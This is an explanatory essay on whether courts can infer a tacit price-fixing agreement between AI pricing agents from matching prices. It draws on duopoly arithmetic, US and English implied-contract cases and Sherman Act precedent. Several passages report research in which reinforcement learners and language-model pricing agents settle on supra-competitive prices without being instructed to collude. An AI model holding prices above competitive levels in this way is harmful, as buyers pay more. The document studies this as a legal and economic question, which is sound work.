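# Inferring a tacit agreement between AI pricing or trading agents from their conduct

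## Why matching prices can mean three different things

An agreement implied in fact is a real agreement that the parties never put into words, so a court infers it from their conduct and the circumstances. It differs from an obligation the law imposes on people who never agreed. Competition law depends on the idea of implied agreements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against price-fixing, covers only agreements. In *White v. R.M. Packer Co* (2011), a case about gasoline prices on Martha's Vineyard, the First Circuit confirmed that tacit agreements count as well as express ones. Lawyers call the shared understanding that makes an agreement a "meeting of minds", and courts usually judge it by outward conduct.

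Sellers now leave much of their pricing to software. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of over 1,600 best-selling Amazon items in which more than a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have since adopted pricing tools that use generative AI. When two such programs set the same high price without ever exchanging a message, it is unclear whether a court may infer an agreement from their conduct.

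Suppose two rival shops sell similar coffee grinders, which cost each of them 1.00 to supply. Each shop has a software agent that sets its prices, and the shop is called the agent's principal. The agents can see each other's posted prices and have no other contact. After a few weeks both charge 1.92. Both prices stay there all year except for one week in June, when shop A's price drops to 1.60, shop B's does the same a day later, and both then return to 1.92. Lawyers call it parallel conduct when rivals do the same thing, whatever the reason.

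The agents may have acted independently, meaning that each would have done the same whatever its rival's strategy was. Perhaps both shops charge cost plus 92 per cent, a rule of thumb from the same trade handbook. If their supplier cut its price by a sixth for a week in June, and the offer reached shop A a day early, the rule would produce 1.60 on exactly the days each shop charged it. The handbook and the supplier would then be a common cause, a shared input that makes agents act alike without reacting to each other.

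Or the agents may have reacted to each other without agreeing on anything. Each keeps its price at 1.92 because the other would match a cut. In June shop A's agent cut its price, shop B's agent matched it, and A's agent abandoned the cut. This is interdependent behaviour, and economists call it tacit collusion when it holds prices above the competitive level. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1993) described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful".

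Or both sides may have had an understanding that neither would sell below 1.92. In that case, the June week was a breach followed by a return to the terms. That would be a tacit agreement, which is illegal if it fixes prices.

Legal writers do not use "tacit agreement" and "tacit collusion" uniformly. In its guide to Section 1, the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts, imagines four gas stations at one crossroads. One owner raises its price, and the other three see the sign and separately decide to follow. The Center calls this a tacit agreement but explains that it is lawful. It adds that "meeting of the minds" can lose its meaning in such a market, since owners who all follow a leader have in some sense met minds. The First Circuit uses "tacit agreement" for the unlawful kind of conduct and "tacit collusion" for the lawful kind. Its usage is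 safer because it gives lawful and unlawful conduct different names.

### A market with two sellers

Some arithmetic shows why sellers might hold a high price without agreeing to. Calvano and colleagues tested their pricing programs in a small artificial market that later researchers have reused many times. Two sellers each offer one product of quality 2 at a cost of 1 per unit. Buyers choose between the two products and buying nothing, and a parameter of 0.25 sets how sharply they respond to price differences (the smaller it is, the more readily they switch). Economists call this logit demand. Each product has an attraction A that falls as its price p rises, buying nothing has an attraction of 1, and each seller's share of the potential buyers is its share of the total attraction:

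A₁ = exp((2 − p₁) / 0.25)

q₁ = A₁ / (A₁ + A₂ + 1)

profit₁ = (p₁ − 1) × q₁

The competitive benchmark is the price at which no seller can increase its profit in a single round by changing only its own price (the one-shot Nash equilibrium). In this market it is about 1.47. At that price, each seller serves 47 per cent of potential buyers and earns about 0.223 a round. If one seller alone moved to either 1.40 or 1.55, its profit would fall to about 0.218, because the extra buyers at 1.40 wouldn't make up for earning less on each, and the higher earnings per buyer at 1.55 wouldn't make up for the buyers lost.

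A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92 for each. More than a quarter of potential buyers would then buy nothing, but profit per product would rise to about 0.337. Two separate sellers would both benefit from charging this price, but each has a reason to undercut it. If one charges the monopoly price, the other maximizes its profit for that round by charging about 1.66, which brings it 62 per cent of potential buyers and a profit of about 0.412.

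| Situation | Own price | Rival's price | Own profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the competitive price | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both at the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Best one-round undercut | 1.662 | 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

If the sellers met only once, the undercut would pay and the high price would collapse. Shops meet every day, however, and a rival can answer tomorrow. The simplest answer is the "grim trigger": charge the monopoly price as long as the other seller does, and after any cut charge the competitive price for ever. Whether that threat deters a cut depends on patience, which economists measure with a discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. Holding the high price is worth 0.3375 / (1 − δ). Cutting is worth 0.4117 now and 0.2229 in every later round. Holding is at least as good when

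δ ≥ (0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229) = 0.0742 / 0.1888 ≈ 0.39

Calvano and colleagues put the threshold at about 40 per cent for the same market. The formula is standard, and *Sustainability of Collusion and Market Transparency in a Sequential Search Market* (2021) describes the result as well established for endlessly repeated markets where sellers can observe each other almost perfectly.

A threshold of 0.39 is very low. A price cut is worthwhile only if a seller values tomorrow's profit at less than two fifths of today's, and a shop that reprices daily has a discount factor (δ) close to 1. At δ = 0.95, the future loss from a cut is about 29 times the immediate gain. Under a reward-and-punishment strategy, sellers answer a cut with low prices for a time and then return to high ones. In this market, a single round at the competitive price is enough to deter a cut once δ reaches about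 0.65. The threat is also credible, because at the competitive price neither seller can do better by changing its price alone.

More sellers make the high price harder to hold. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) extends the market to four sellers, where the competitive price falls to 1.33 and the monopoly price rises to 2.05. A seller that cuts to 1.50 while the other three hold 2.05 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and reduces each rival's to 0.08. Applying the grim-trigger calculation to this market gives a threshold of about 0.56, which a shop that reprices every day still meets easily.

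This arithmetic doesn't explain how the sellers get to 1.92, since charging 1.47 for ever is also stable at any level of patience. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, reduced the same market to three prices (competitive, monopoly and the midpoint) and counted 101 distinct pairs of strategies that are stable for some discount factor. The main outcome is the competitive price in 28 of them, the midpoint in 48 and the monopoly price in 25. Even with so many stable possibilities, two sellers who reach the same high price need not have agreed on it, because leading and following can partly substitute for talking. In the First Circuit's account of Martha's Vineyard, a station that raises its price risks little, because it can drop back before many customers leave, and its rivals have their own reasons to follow.

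### Measuring how high the prices are

Researchers usually summarise an outcome in this market with the collusion index, which expresses profit above the competitive benchmark as a share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit:

index = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit index is 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 at full monopoly. If both sellers charge about 1.70, midway between the competitive and monopoly prices, each earns 0.304, and the index is (0.304 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223), or about 0.71. (Eschenbaum and Meylahn report 0.70.) The index is well above one half because the first price increases above the competitive level add the most profit.

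The index can be low even when prices are high. If both sellers overshot and charged 2.35, they would lose so many buyers that each would again earn 0.223, and the index would be 0. Lee therefore also reports an index based on prices instead of profits. A high index also does not identify the cause. Calvano and colleagues insist that high prices alone do not prove collusion even in the economists' sense, which requires a scheme of reward and punishment, because the programs may have failed to find their most profitable price.

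A serious alternative to tacit agreement is that the programs misjudge demand. Suppose both sellers charge 1.70. If one alone moves to 1.75, it loses about 11 per cent of its sales, but if both move together, each loses under 3 per cent. A program that ignores its rival estimates demand only from its own prices and sales. If the two prices happen to have moved together, it attributes the 3 per cent loss to its own price rise, greatly underestimates how sensitive buyers are to its price, and recommends a still higher one. The program acts independently, because its rule doesn't refer to the rival, although the rival's prices have affected its sales data.

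The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. In simulations of such sellers in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), final prices ranged from near-competitive to near-collusive. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) proves that the necessary correlation can arise by itself. The sellers experiment separately for a while, then start acting on their faulty estimates, and their prices begin to move together. Two other 2026 analyses discussed in that paper found that prices return to the competitive level when the sellers keep experimenting separately in every round, so a small design choice can determine whether independent programs end up looking like a cartel.

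A price log cannot show which mechanism was at work. As Fish and colleagues point out, pricing data record only what the agents actually did, not the threats that may have kept them doing it. If a threat works, nobody cuts prices, and the punishment never appears in the log. A year of prices at 1.92 would therefore look the same under the handbook rule, the threat and the understanding. The June week is also ambiguous. The supplier's invoices could rule out the discount, but a lawful standoff and an unlawful cartel would both produce a cut, a matching cut and a return to 1.92.

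### Three kinds of pricing agent

The evidence beyond the log depends on the kind of software that set the prices. A fixed-rule program follows instructions that a person wrote, such as "match the cheapest rival but never go below 1.30", so anyone with the code can read its strategy. A reinforcement learner starts without a strategy and finds one by trial and error. The learners that Calvano and colleagues built keep a table that lists every combination of last round's prices and, for each one, the estimated long-run value of every price they could charge next. They mostly pick the price with the highest value, sometimes try another at random, and adjust the table as profits come in, typically over hundreds of thousands of rounds. They reached high prices without any instruction to collude. A language-model agent gets its goal in words. Lee tells each model that it is a firm's pricing manager,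 that it should maximise cumulative profit over the long run, and what its costs and price limits are. Every round, the model receives a table of recent prices with its own sales and profits, and it replies with a price and two short notes for its own later use. Lee never mentions coordination or rivals' strategies in the instructions, yet some of these agents also settle well above the competitive price.

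### The inference under test

The argument from matching conduct to an agreement needs four premises:

1. The law lets conduct and circumstances prove an understanding, without any words.
2. A software agent, or the principal behind it, can have an understanding of the kind the law requires.
3. The observed conduct is likelier if there was an understanding than if there was none.
4. The circumstances exclude the other explanations.

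If all four premises hold, the matching prices prove a tacit agreement. Premise 1 is familiar law for human sellers. Software differs from human sellers on premise 2, because a learner's table holds only numbers and the shop owner who installed it may never have thought about the rival. Premise 3 is a comparison, and the worked market gives a reason to doubt it. Where the threat alone can hold the price at 1.92, a long run of 1.92 is weak evidence of anything more. Premise 4 is needed because conduct can be somewhat more likely under an understanding and still have a more probable innocent cause. Lawyers use the term "plus factor" for evidence beyond parallel conduct that makes an agreement more likely than independent or interdependent behaviour.

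The Martha's Vineyard drivers fell short on premises 3 and 4. Their expert calculated that, over five years, the four stations they sued charged an average of 56 cents a gallon more than stations on nearby Cape Cod. Shipping fuel to the island accounted for only 21 cents of the difference. The First Circuit still upheld the lower court's decision to rule for the stations without a trial. Most of the drivers' evidence showed only that sellers on the island could keep prices high by watching each other, and the rest did not tend to exclude the possibility that the stations had done so.

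## What an agreement implied in fact requires

American courts developed much of the law on wordless agreements in claims for money against the federal government. They still use the formula from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. United States* (1923), in which a railroad sought payment for housing soldiers.

In 1917 the railroad owned eight piers at Locust Point, near Baltimore, and leased one of them to the army. A fire, probably arson, then destroyed or damaged two others. The railroad's president and the army's local quartermaster, Colonel Kimball, each asked the Secretary of War for guards, and the railroad offered a wrecking train as quarters. When the railroad moved the train away, the guards had to live in tents in very cold weather. Most of them came from Baltimore, and their relatives complained to railroad officials. The colonel remarked several times that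 the men ought to have better quarters. When a railroad agent suggested fitting up an unused shed, he agreed that it would be a fine thing to make them comfortable. The railroad drew up plans, asked the troops' commander whether they would do, and finished the work in late December, more than a week before anyone mentioned payment.

Under the Dent Act of 1919, people who had spent money on the war effort could recover it if they had relied on an "agreement, express or implied" with an authorised officer. The railroad claimed an implied one. The Court said that an agreement implied in fact rests on a "meeting of minds", which a court infers, as a fact, from conduct that shows the parties' "tacit understanding" in the light of the surrounding circumstances. There must be "some intelligible conduct, act or sign" of it. No agreement to pay arises from an act of kindness, from work by someone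 who did not expect payment, or from unusual expenses incurred without notice. An agreement also does not arise when the circumstances explain events "on a ground more probable than that of a promise of recompense". Colonel Kimball had not ordered the barracks, and the railroad had apparently built them for the comfort of the men guarding its property.

Conduct does not prove an understanding if a party's own purposes fully explain it. The two coffee-grinder shops can explain their prices in the same way. A patient seller that expects its rival to respond to any price cut earns more by staying at 1.92, so shop A has a reason to hold its price even without a promise from shop B.

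The railroad, though, wanted comfortable guards whatever the army did in return, whereas shop A holds its price only because of how it expects shop B to react. A companion case, also called *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Company v. United States* (1923), is closer to the shops' situation. The railroad was building a branch line past a new army depot at Curtis Bay. Army officers insisted that the depot urgently needed the track, so the railroad dropped its fixed-rate contractor, hired another on a cost-plus basis and had crews work day and night. It then claimed the extra $85,474. The Court refused to infer an agreement, because the railroad had chosen the expensive method itself and neither side had hinted at reimbursement. The Court also observed that the depot's freight would necessarily bring the railroad revenue. The railroad could have hurried because it expected the army to send that freight,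 and acting on a prediction of what someone else will do is not agreeing with them.

Two other claims against the government bear on what a price log can prove. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Southern Pacific Co. v. United States* (1926), a railroad had filed a special tariff for urgent military shipments, and the army then shipped goods by that service. The Court would not infer a promise to pay the special rate without proof that the army's contracting officers knew of the rate. Shop B's agent can see shop A's price, but the alleged term of their bargain is a commitment about future prices, which neither shop has posted. In *Harley v. United States* (1905), an employee of the government's printing bureau had patented a device for its presses. The bureau used the device for many years with his knowledge and consent, but his claim for payment still failed. In the barracks case, the Court cited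 *Harley* as a case in which the user understood that the owner would neither expect nor demand payment. A long and mutually convenient pattern, such as a year at 1.92, can therefore exist without an agreement.

Courts do sometimes draw this inference. According to a footnote in the barracks opinion, a court will infer an agreement to pay when the government uses someone's property without claiming any right to it and the owner consents in the expectation of payment. The government then takes something it would ordinarily have to pay for, whereas neither shop takes anything of that kind from the other.

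### Implied in fact and implied in law

Courts sometimes treat people as if they had made a promise because justice requires it, which lawyers call an agreement implied in law. For example, a person who obtained money by fraud must repay it, and lawyers once explained that duty by pretending the person had promised to. In the barracks opinion, the court calls this kind of agreement a fiction and distinguishes it from an agreement that a court infers as a fact.

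The distinction limits what buyers can argue about high prices. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements, so a court that found that the two shops had agreed merely because a price of 1.92 hurts buyers would be inventing a promise in order to impose a duty. A collusion index near 1 measures how much the sellers have gained, not whether they consented to anything.

In *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court firmly separated agreements implied in fact from obligations implied in law. During the Vietnam War, the government had chemical companies make the defoliant Agent Orange to its detailed specifications. Veterans later sued the manufacturers, who settled by creating a $180 million fund. Two of them, Hercules and Thompson, asked the government to reimburse their shares of about $18.8 million and $3.1 million, plus legal costs. Thompson argued that the government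 must have agreed to cover its losses because it had compelled Thompson to produce the chemical, knew more about the hazards and had partly taken over its plant. The Court replied that such circumstances matter only to the extent that they help show what the parties in fact agreed. An appeal to "simple fairness" also failed, because the courts that hear these claims have no power over purely equitable ones.

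The majority also limited how far one inference can support another. A customer who supplies detailed specifications implicitly warrants that a contractor who follows them can do the job, but that warranty does not imply a promise to pay for the contractor's settlements with third parties. Similarly, the June week may show that each shop watches the other and responds, but a commitment never to sell below 1.92 is a much larger conclusion and needs its own evidence.

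Justice Breyer, joined by Justice O'Connor, dissented. He thought that whether a promise is implied depends heavily on the circumstances, including the negotiations and the background understandings of law and industry practice, and that the record was too thin to rule one out. The disagreement matters for pricing software because the most informative evidence, such as the owner's instructions or what the vendor told its customers, is usually in the defendants' files. A judge who follows Breyer would be slower to dismiss a claim before the buyers had seen those files.

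### Testing the elements on two pricing agents

An implied agreement needs the same elements as an express one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Court of Federal Claims Provides Guidance on Implied-in-Fact Contracts*, a law firm's note on *Panther Brands v. United States* (2019), lists them for contracts with the government:

- mutual intent to contract
- an unambiguous offer and acceptance
- consideration, meaning something that each side gives in exchange for what the other gives
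- a representative with actual authority to bind the government

The law review article *Implied-in-Law and Implied-in-Fact Contracts* explains that courts infer the elements of an agreement implied in fact from what the parties did. Nobody has to state the offer or the acceptance.

An agreement implied in fact requires intent on both sides. Suppose shop A's owner raises the price to 1.92, hoping shop B will follow, and shop B's agent follows because its past sales data favour the higher price. Only one side has anything like the required intent, but the log would look the same if both did.

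Offer and acceptance are hard to identify from prices alone. Shop A's increase could be an offer and shop B's matching increase an acceptance, but shops post prices for buyers, and several bargains fit the same two moves. The terms might be "neither of us sells below 1.92", or they might be "shop B never goes lower than shop A". Shop A's cut in June broke the first agreement, but nobody broke the second, because shop B only matched the cut. If a court can't tell whether the June cut was a breach, it doesn't know what the parties are supposed to have agreed.

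The profit that each shop gives up by not undercutting, about 0.074 in the first round, could be consideration only if the shops gave it up in exchange for each other's restraint. Section 17 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US contract law reproduced in Open Casebook's *Assent*, requires a bargain in which both sides assent to an exchange. Each shop's restraint benefits the other, but if each holds back only because a cut would cost it more later, neither gives its restraint in return for the other's. A court would have to establish an understanding between the shops before it could call the restraint consideration, so the restraint can't also serve as proof of that understanding.

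Lack of authority defeated the claim in *Panther Brands*. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a National Guard sergeant told an IndyCar racing team that the Guard would renew its sponsorship for 2014, and the team said it spent heavily to prepare. The sergeant's written delegation expressly denied him the power to commit government money, so there was no contract. The barracks claim had the same defect, because none of the officers at Locust Point had authority to order the work. A shop owner who installs pricing software plainly authorises it to set prices, but making bargains with a rival would require further permission. It is also disputed whether a program can assent to anything on its owner's behalf.

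### What a reasonable observer would conclude

Courts apply an objective theory of assent because the psychological test that "meeting of minds" suggests, which would be awkward for software, is hard to apply even to people. An old English judge, quoted in *Assent Of The Parties*, remarked that "even the devil does not know what the thought of man is". In Williston's version of the theory, given in *Assent May Be Expressed By Acts*, words and acts have the meaning that a reasonable person present would put on them in the circumstances.

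The textbook illustration is *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case that Open Casebook reprints. Over drinks in a restaurant, Zehmer wrote on the back of a guest check that he and his wife would sell their farm to Lucy for $50,000, and the couple signed it. Zehmer later insisted that he had been joking and had whispered as much to his wife. The court enforced the sale whatever Zehmer privately intended, because the two men had discussed terms for some forty minutes and Lucy had good reason to take the document seriously.

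Under section 19 of the Restatement, people can assent by acts alone, or even by failing to act, but only if they do so on purpose and at least have reason to know that the other side may take their conduct as a sign of agreement. This condition may limit how much the objective theory helps someone prove an agreement between programs. The theory appears to make proof easier because the programs' conduct would only have to look like assent, and nobody would have to show that the programs had thoughts.

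A price change rarely meets that condition, because it has an ordinary meaning that involves no rival. A reasonable observer who sees shop A raise its price from 1.47 to 1.92 will suppose that the shop wants to earn more on each grinder. Shop A's owner has reason to know that shop B will notice the new price and perhaps follow it. Expecting either response doesn't give the owner reason to know that shop B will read the price as a promise. The conclusion might change if the price had no commercial purpose, for example if it jumped to 9.99 for one minute every night when the site had no visitors and shop B's price always rose the next morning.

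The two sides may also interpret the same move differently. Under section 20, there is no mutual assent if they attach materially different meanings to what they did and neither knows or has reason to know the other's meaning. That rule would apply if shop A's owner meant the increase as an invitation and shop B's software treated it as another figure in its sales data.

Courts still ask these questions about silent conduct online. In *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (9th Cir. 2025), JustAnswer argued that people who used its website had accepted its terms of service. The judges asked whether the users had enough notice of the terms, and whether their use of the site fairly signalled agreement. They found no meeting of the minds, even though JustAnswer, unlike the two shops, had put its terms in writing.

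### The English counterfactual test

English judges ask what the parties would have done without a contract. *The Aramis* (1989) concerned whether a shipping company had an implied contract with the holder of a bill of lading, the document that entitles its holder to collect a cargo. Lord Justice Bingham held that a claim of implied contract fails if the parties "would or might have acted exactly as they did" without one. The claimant must identify conduct that points to the alleged contract, or at least conduct that is inconsistent with there being no contract.

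The rule uses "would" because behaviour that would have been the same with or without a contract is equally likely in both cases, so it cannot show which is true. The word "might" makes the rule stricter than the American one, because an English claimant can lose to an explanation that is merely possible. In the barracks case, the Court declined to infer an agreement when another explanation was more probable.

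In *Baird Textile Holdings Ltd v Marks & Spencer Plc* (2001), the England and Wales Court of Appeal applied the test to a relationship far closer than that between two rival shops. Baird had supplied clothes to Marks & Spencer for thirty years when the retailer ended the arrangement without warning in October 1999. A former chairman of Marks & Spencer gave evidence of the understanding "once a major supplier to M&S, always a supplier". From 1990 to 1998, Baird's share of what the retailer bought from its four main clothing suppliers stayed between 15.7 and 18.9 per cent. Baird claimed £53.6 million, arguing that Marks & Spencer had broken an implied contract to keep buying reasonable quantities until it gave reasonable notice, which Baird put at three years.

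The claim failed without a trial. Marks & Spencer had allocated its orders afresh each year without a formula, so the steady share did not show a commitment, and goodwill and mutual advantage were enough to explain three decades of cooperation. Baird itself argued that the retailer had deliberately avoided an express contract to stay flexible. The judges also found no objective standard for a "reasonable" quantity or price, and they took the vagueness of the supposed terms as further evidence that the parties had not meant to bind themselves.

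The price log of the two grinder shops also fails this test. Two shops might have charged exactly these prices all year, including the June week, without any understanding between them, if they followed the same handbook or each feared the other's response to a price cut.

Different conduct could support inferring an agreement. Suppose shop B sold far more grinders than shop A one month, then bought grinders from shop A at full retail price until their sales were equal. Those purchases would be hard to explain by a pricing handbook or an ordinary fear of undercutting, but an arrangement to share the market would explain them.

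### Borrowing a contract rule to prove a cartel

If shop A sued shop B for breaking a promise to charge 1.92, shop A would lose even with a signed document. Open Casebook's *Contracts* gives the Restatement's definition of a void contract as a promise for whose breach the law provides no remedy. A price-fixing bargain is void because Section 1 makes it illegal and courts do not enforce illegal bargains. Competition lawyers therefore borrow the doctrine of implied agreement only to prove that an understanding existed. Usually a buyer or a public authority is trying to prove it, and both supposed parties deny it.

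Several of the contract-law requirements serve no purpose in antitrust law. Price-fixers don't need to intend a legally binding commitment, and most would not want one. This matters especially for the English cases. In *Baird*, the England and Wales Court of Appeal readily accepted that the supplier had understood the relationship to be long-term, and rejected only the supplier's claim that this created a legal obligation. A factual understanding between rivals about their prices would be enough to violate Section 1. The counterfactual test can still help if one asks whether the parties might have acted as they did without any understanding, rather than without a contract.

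The objective theory of assent also has less justification here. It protects people like Lucy, who reasonably believed he had bought Zehmer's farm and arranged the money and a lawyer within two days. Contract law holds Zehmer to the appearance of agreement because Lucy relied on it. Buyers of coffee grinders have not relied on any apparent promise between the two shops, so an apparent agreement helps them only as evidence of a real one.

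The illegality of price-fixing affects what can be inferred from a legal prohibition or from silence. In *Hercules*, a statute barred federal officials from promising money that Congress had not appropriated, and the U.S. Supreme Court treated that prohibition as strong evidence that no official had made such a promise. Applied to price-fixing, the same reasoning would make the law against cartels evidence that cartels do not exist. The railroad's silence about payment counted against it because people who expect payment normally say so. People who fix prices have good reason to keep quiet, so the absence of messages between two shop owners is much weaker evidence that they had no understanding.

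## How competition courts infer agreement from parallel conduct

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) forbids any "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Courts read the three nouns together as requiring some form of agreement, as the Third Circuit explained in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a dispute over hotel-pricing software. A shop that decides on its own to raise prices, however high, therefore does not violate Section 1. Section 2 covers a single firm only if it monopolises a market or tries to. Rivals who are proven to have agreed on prices can't defend themselves by arguing that the prices were reasonable, so price-fixing cases are mostly disputes over whether the rivals agreed.

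### The early cases

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States* (1939), the manager of two affiliated Texas cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors, which supplied about 75 per cent of the country's first-class feature films. One of the chains, Interstate, ran nearly all the cinemas that showed new films first in six Texas cities, and most of these cinemas charged 40 cents or more for a good evening seat. The manager wanted the distributors to require the cheaper cinemas that showed the films later to charge at least 25 cents and stop showing them in double bills. Each letter named all eight addressees, so every distributor knew its competitors had received the same demands. The distributors then imposed the restrictions.

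No witness described an agreement among the distributors, but the Court inferred one. A distributor that imposed the restrictions alone risked losing business to the other seven, whereas all eight could gain by acting together. The Court added that competitors conspire if they accept an invitation to join a plan that restrains trade, knowing that the plan calls for joint action. The distributors had also failed to call as witnesses the executives who made the decisions, and the Court held this against them: "Silence then becomes evidence of the most convincing character." The two grinder shops have nothing like the Texas letter, since a posted price of 1.92 reaches both shops but contains no plan or invitation to join one.

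In *American Tobacco Co. v. U.S.* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court came closer to inferring agreement from prices. The three biggest American cigarette makers had charged identical list prices since 1928. On 23 June 1931, during the Depression, Reynolds raised the price of Camels from $6.40 to $6.85 a thousand without warning. American and Liggett raised their leading brands to the same price that day, although tobacco leaf was at its cheapest since 1905. American's president gave his reason as "the opportunity of making some money". Liggett's officials thought the increase was a mistake but said they had to match it or their rivals would have more to spend on advertising. Brands selling at 10 cents a packet then grew from 0.28 per cent of the market to 22.78 per cent in seventeen months. The three companies cut their prices to $5.50, at which Camels and Lucky Strikes lost money, and raised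 them again after the cheap brands had lost most of their gains.

These prices look much like the grinder log, with a leader, a quick match and a shared retreat. The jury that convicted the companies also had evidence that none of them would buy at a new tobacco auction unless the others attended, and that they consulted one another about which towns deserved an auction. The Court said that conspirators can reach a "meeting of minds" through a course of dealing, without exchanging words. But it had agreed to decide only whether the crime of monopolisation requires the actual exclusion of competitors, so it never had to decide whether the prices alone would have proved a conspiracy.

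In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), every major distributor had refused to supply new films to the Crest, a cinema six miles from downtown Baltimore. They gave similar reasons, saying that the Crest competed with the downtown cinemas and drew its customers from an area less than a tenth as large. The Crest's owner sued, and a jury found for the distributors. The owner argued that the judge should have ruled in its favour without leaving the question to the jury, partly because the same companies had conspired over such restrictions before. The Court disagreed, holding that a jury may infer agreement from parallel conduct but doesn't have to, and that parallel conduct is not in itself an offence. Time magazine called the ruling a change of heart, because five years earlier the Court had accepted cement companies' identical price lists as ample evidence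 of conspiracy.

### Evidence that tends to exclude independent action

Juries could still infer agreement from parallel conduct, so the Court next had to decide how much evidence that inference required. In *Monsanto Co. v. Spray-Rite Service Corp.* (1984), Monsanto had stopped supplying a discount herbicide seller after other distributors complained about its prices. Manufacturers may choose their dealers, and dealers often complain, so the Court held that a termination that follows complaints does not prove an agreement. The plaintiff needs evidence that tends to exclude the possibility of independent action and points to "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". The Court upheld the jury verdict for Spray-Rite because it had such evidence, including testimony that Monsanto had threatened to limit supplies to other distributors that undercut its suggested prices.

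In this rule, courts use "independent" for any conduct without an agreement, including what economists call interdependent behaviour. A plaintiff who proves only that shop A was watching shop B therefore hasn't excluded independent action in the courts' sense. The word "tends" means that the plaintiff does not have to disprove every innocent explanation.

*Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986) applied the rule at summary judgment, when a judge decides whether the evidence justifies a trial. American television makers accused their Japanese rivals of conspiring for about twenty years to sell at a loss in the United States, drive the American companies out and then charge monopoly prices. The Court thought few companies would accept such prolonged losses for such uncertain profits. It held that plaintiffs with an economically implausible theory need more persuasive evidence than usual, and that conduct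 equally consistent with competition and conspiracy does not by itself support an inference of conspiracy.

In *Matsushita*, the Court worried that a mistaken inference would punish companies for cutting prices, which competition law is meant to encourage. That danger is smaller when the suspicious prices are high. Some lower courts therefore apply the standard less strictly when the alleged conspiracy makes economic sense, as a plan to hold the price of coffee grinders at 1.92 plainly would.

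The Court defined tacit collusion in *Brooke Group* (1993). The cigarette maker Liggett claimed that Brown & Williamson was selling generic cigarettes at a loss to force Liggett to raise its own generic prices, which would restore tacit collusion across the industry. Liggett sued under a price-discrimination statute instead of Section 1, so the Court's famous remark that tacit collusion is "not in itself unlawful" did not decide a conspiracy claim. Liggett lost largely because the Court doubted that cigarette makers could coordinate well enough through "uncertain and ambiguous signals" to recover Brown & Williamson's losses. The Third Circuit now thinks pricing software can remove this difficulty.

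Justice Souter (2007), in *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly*, extended the same caution to complaints, which plaintiffs file before they have access to the defendants' files. Customers had sued four regional telephone companies that allegedly controlled at least 90 per cent of local service in the 48 contiguous states. They claimed that all four had obstructed new competitors and stayed out of one another's territories. The Court dismissed the case because a complaint must contain enough facts to make an agreement plausible, and parallel conduct alone only makes it possible. The majority also worried that companies would settle even weak claims to avoid an expensive search of their files.

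Each company had its own reasons to resist newcomers whatever the others did, so its resistance was independent behaviour. Souter suggested that the former monopolists did not invade neighbouring territories because they were "sitting tight, expecting their neighbors to do the same thing". That explanation is closer to interdependence, but it defeated the claim just as effectively. Both sides accepted that parallel conduct could be enough for a court to plausibly infer conspiracy if several competitors made complex, unprecedented changes to their pricing structures at the same moment for no other discernible reason. The grinder shops might meet that description if they both switched overnight from a single price to the same elaborate timetable of hourly prices.

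*In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation* (Posner, 2015) concerned the four main US mobile carriers, which raised the price of a single text message from as little as 2 cents to 20 cents between 2005 and 2008 while costs were falling. The Seventh Circuit let the case proceed in 2010, and three years of discovery gave the plaintiffs access to the carriers' internal files. The plaintiffs relied chiefly on an email in which a T-Mobile executive called his company's latest increase "colusive" [sic]. In an earlier email, he had written that T-Mobile didn't have to follow the other carriers. Posner reasoned that an agreement on the increases would have put T-Mobile under great pressure to follow.

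Better evidence came from an AT&T executive, who told the president of the carriers' trade association that members tended to give the group "a heads up" before doing something major. Posner discounted it because nobody knew what members had told each other at the meetings and the price increases came only after substantial delays. T-Mobile also charged 5 cents less than Sprint for most of the period. The plaintiffs lost without a trial because their evidence was equally consistent with the carriers having decided separately.

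The carriers said their own studies had found that the price increases would be profitable even if no rival followed. Posner called this argument "overkill", because a company may lawfully raise its price while counting on its competitors to do the same, if it doesn't communicate with them about it. The argument still matters because, if it was true, the carriers may have been acting independently rather than tacitly colluding. A comment in Competition Policy International (2018) warns against confusing the two. Lawyers use "conscious parallelism" as a synonym for tacit collusion, but sellers can knowingly charge the same price without depending on each other to keep it high.

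### Plus factors

The Third Circuit uses a non-exhaustive list of three "plus factors": a motive to fix prices, action against the defendant's own interests, and evidence implying a traditional conspiracy. The court acknowledged in *In re Flat Glass Antitrust Litigation* (2004) that, in pricing cases, the first two largely restate interdependence.

In the grinder market, Shop A has a motive to conspire because joint restraint is profitable, but any seller with few rivals has a similar motive whether or not it conspires. Shop A also appears to act against its interests when it declines to undercut. In this context, the Third Circuit defines action against interest as conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market. Holding the price at 1.92 fits that definition, but it is rational for a shop that expects its rival to respond to a price cut. This evidence helps to rule out independent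 behaviour but does little to distinguish tacit collusion from a tacit agreement.

Evidence of a traditional conspiracy, such as secret meetings or exchanged assurances, can distinguish an agreement from merely parallel conduct. Two pricing agents that never exchange messages leave no such evidence themselves, so a plaintiff would have to find it among their owners or look for conduct that points more strongly to agreement.

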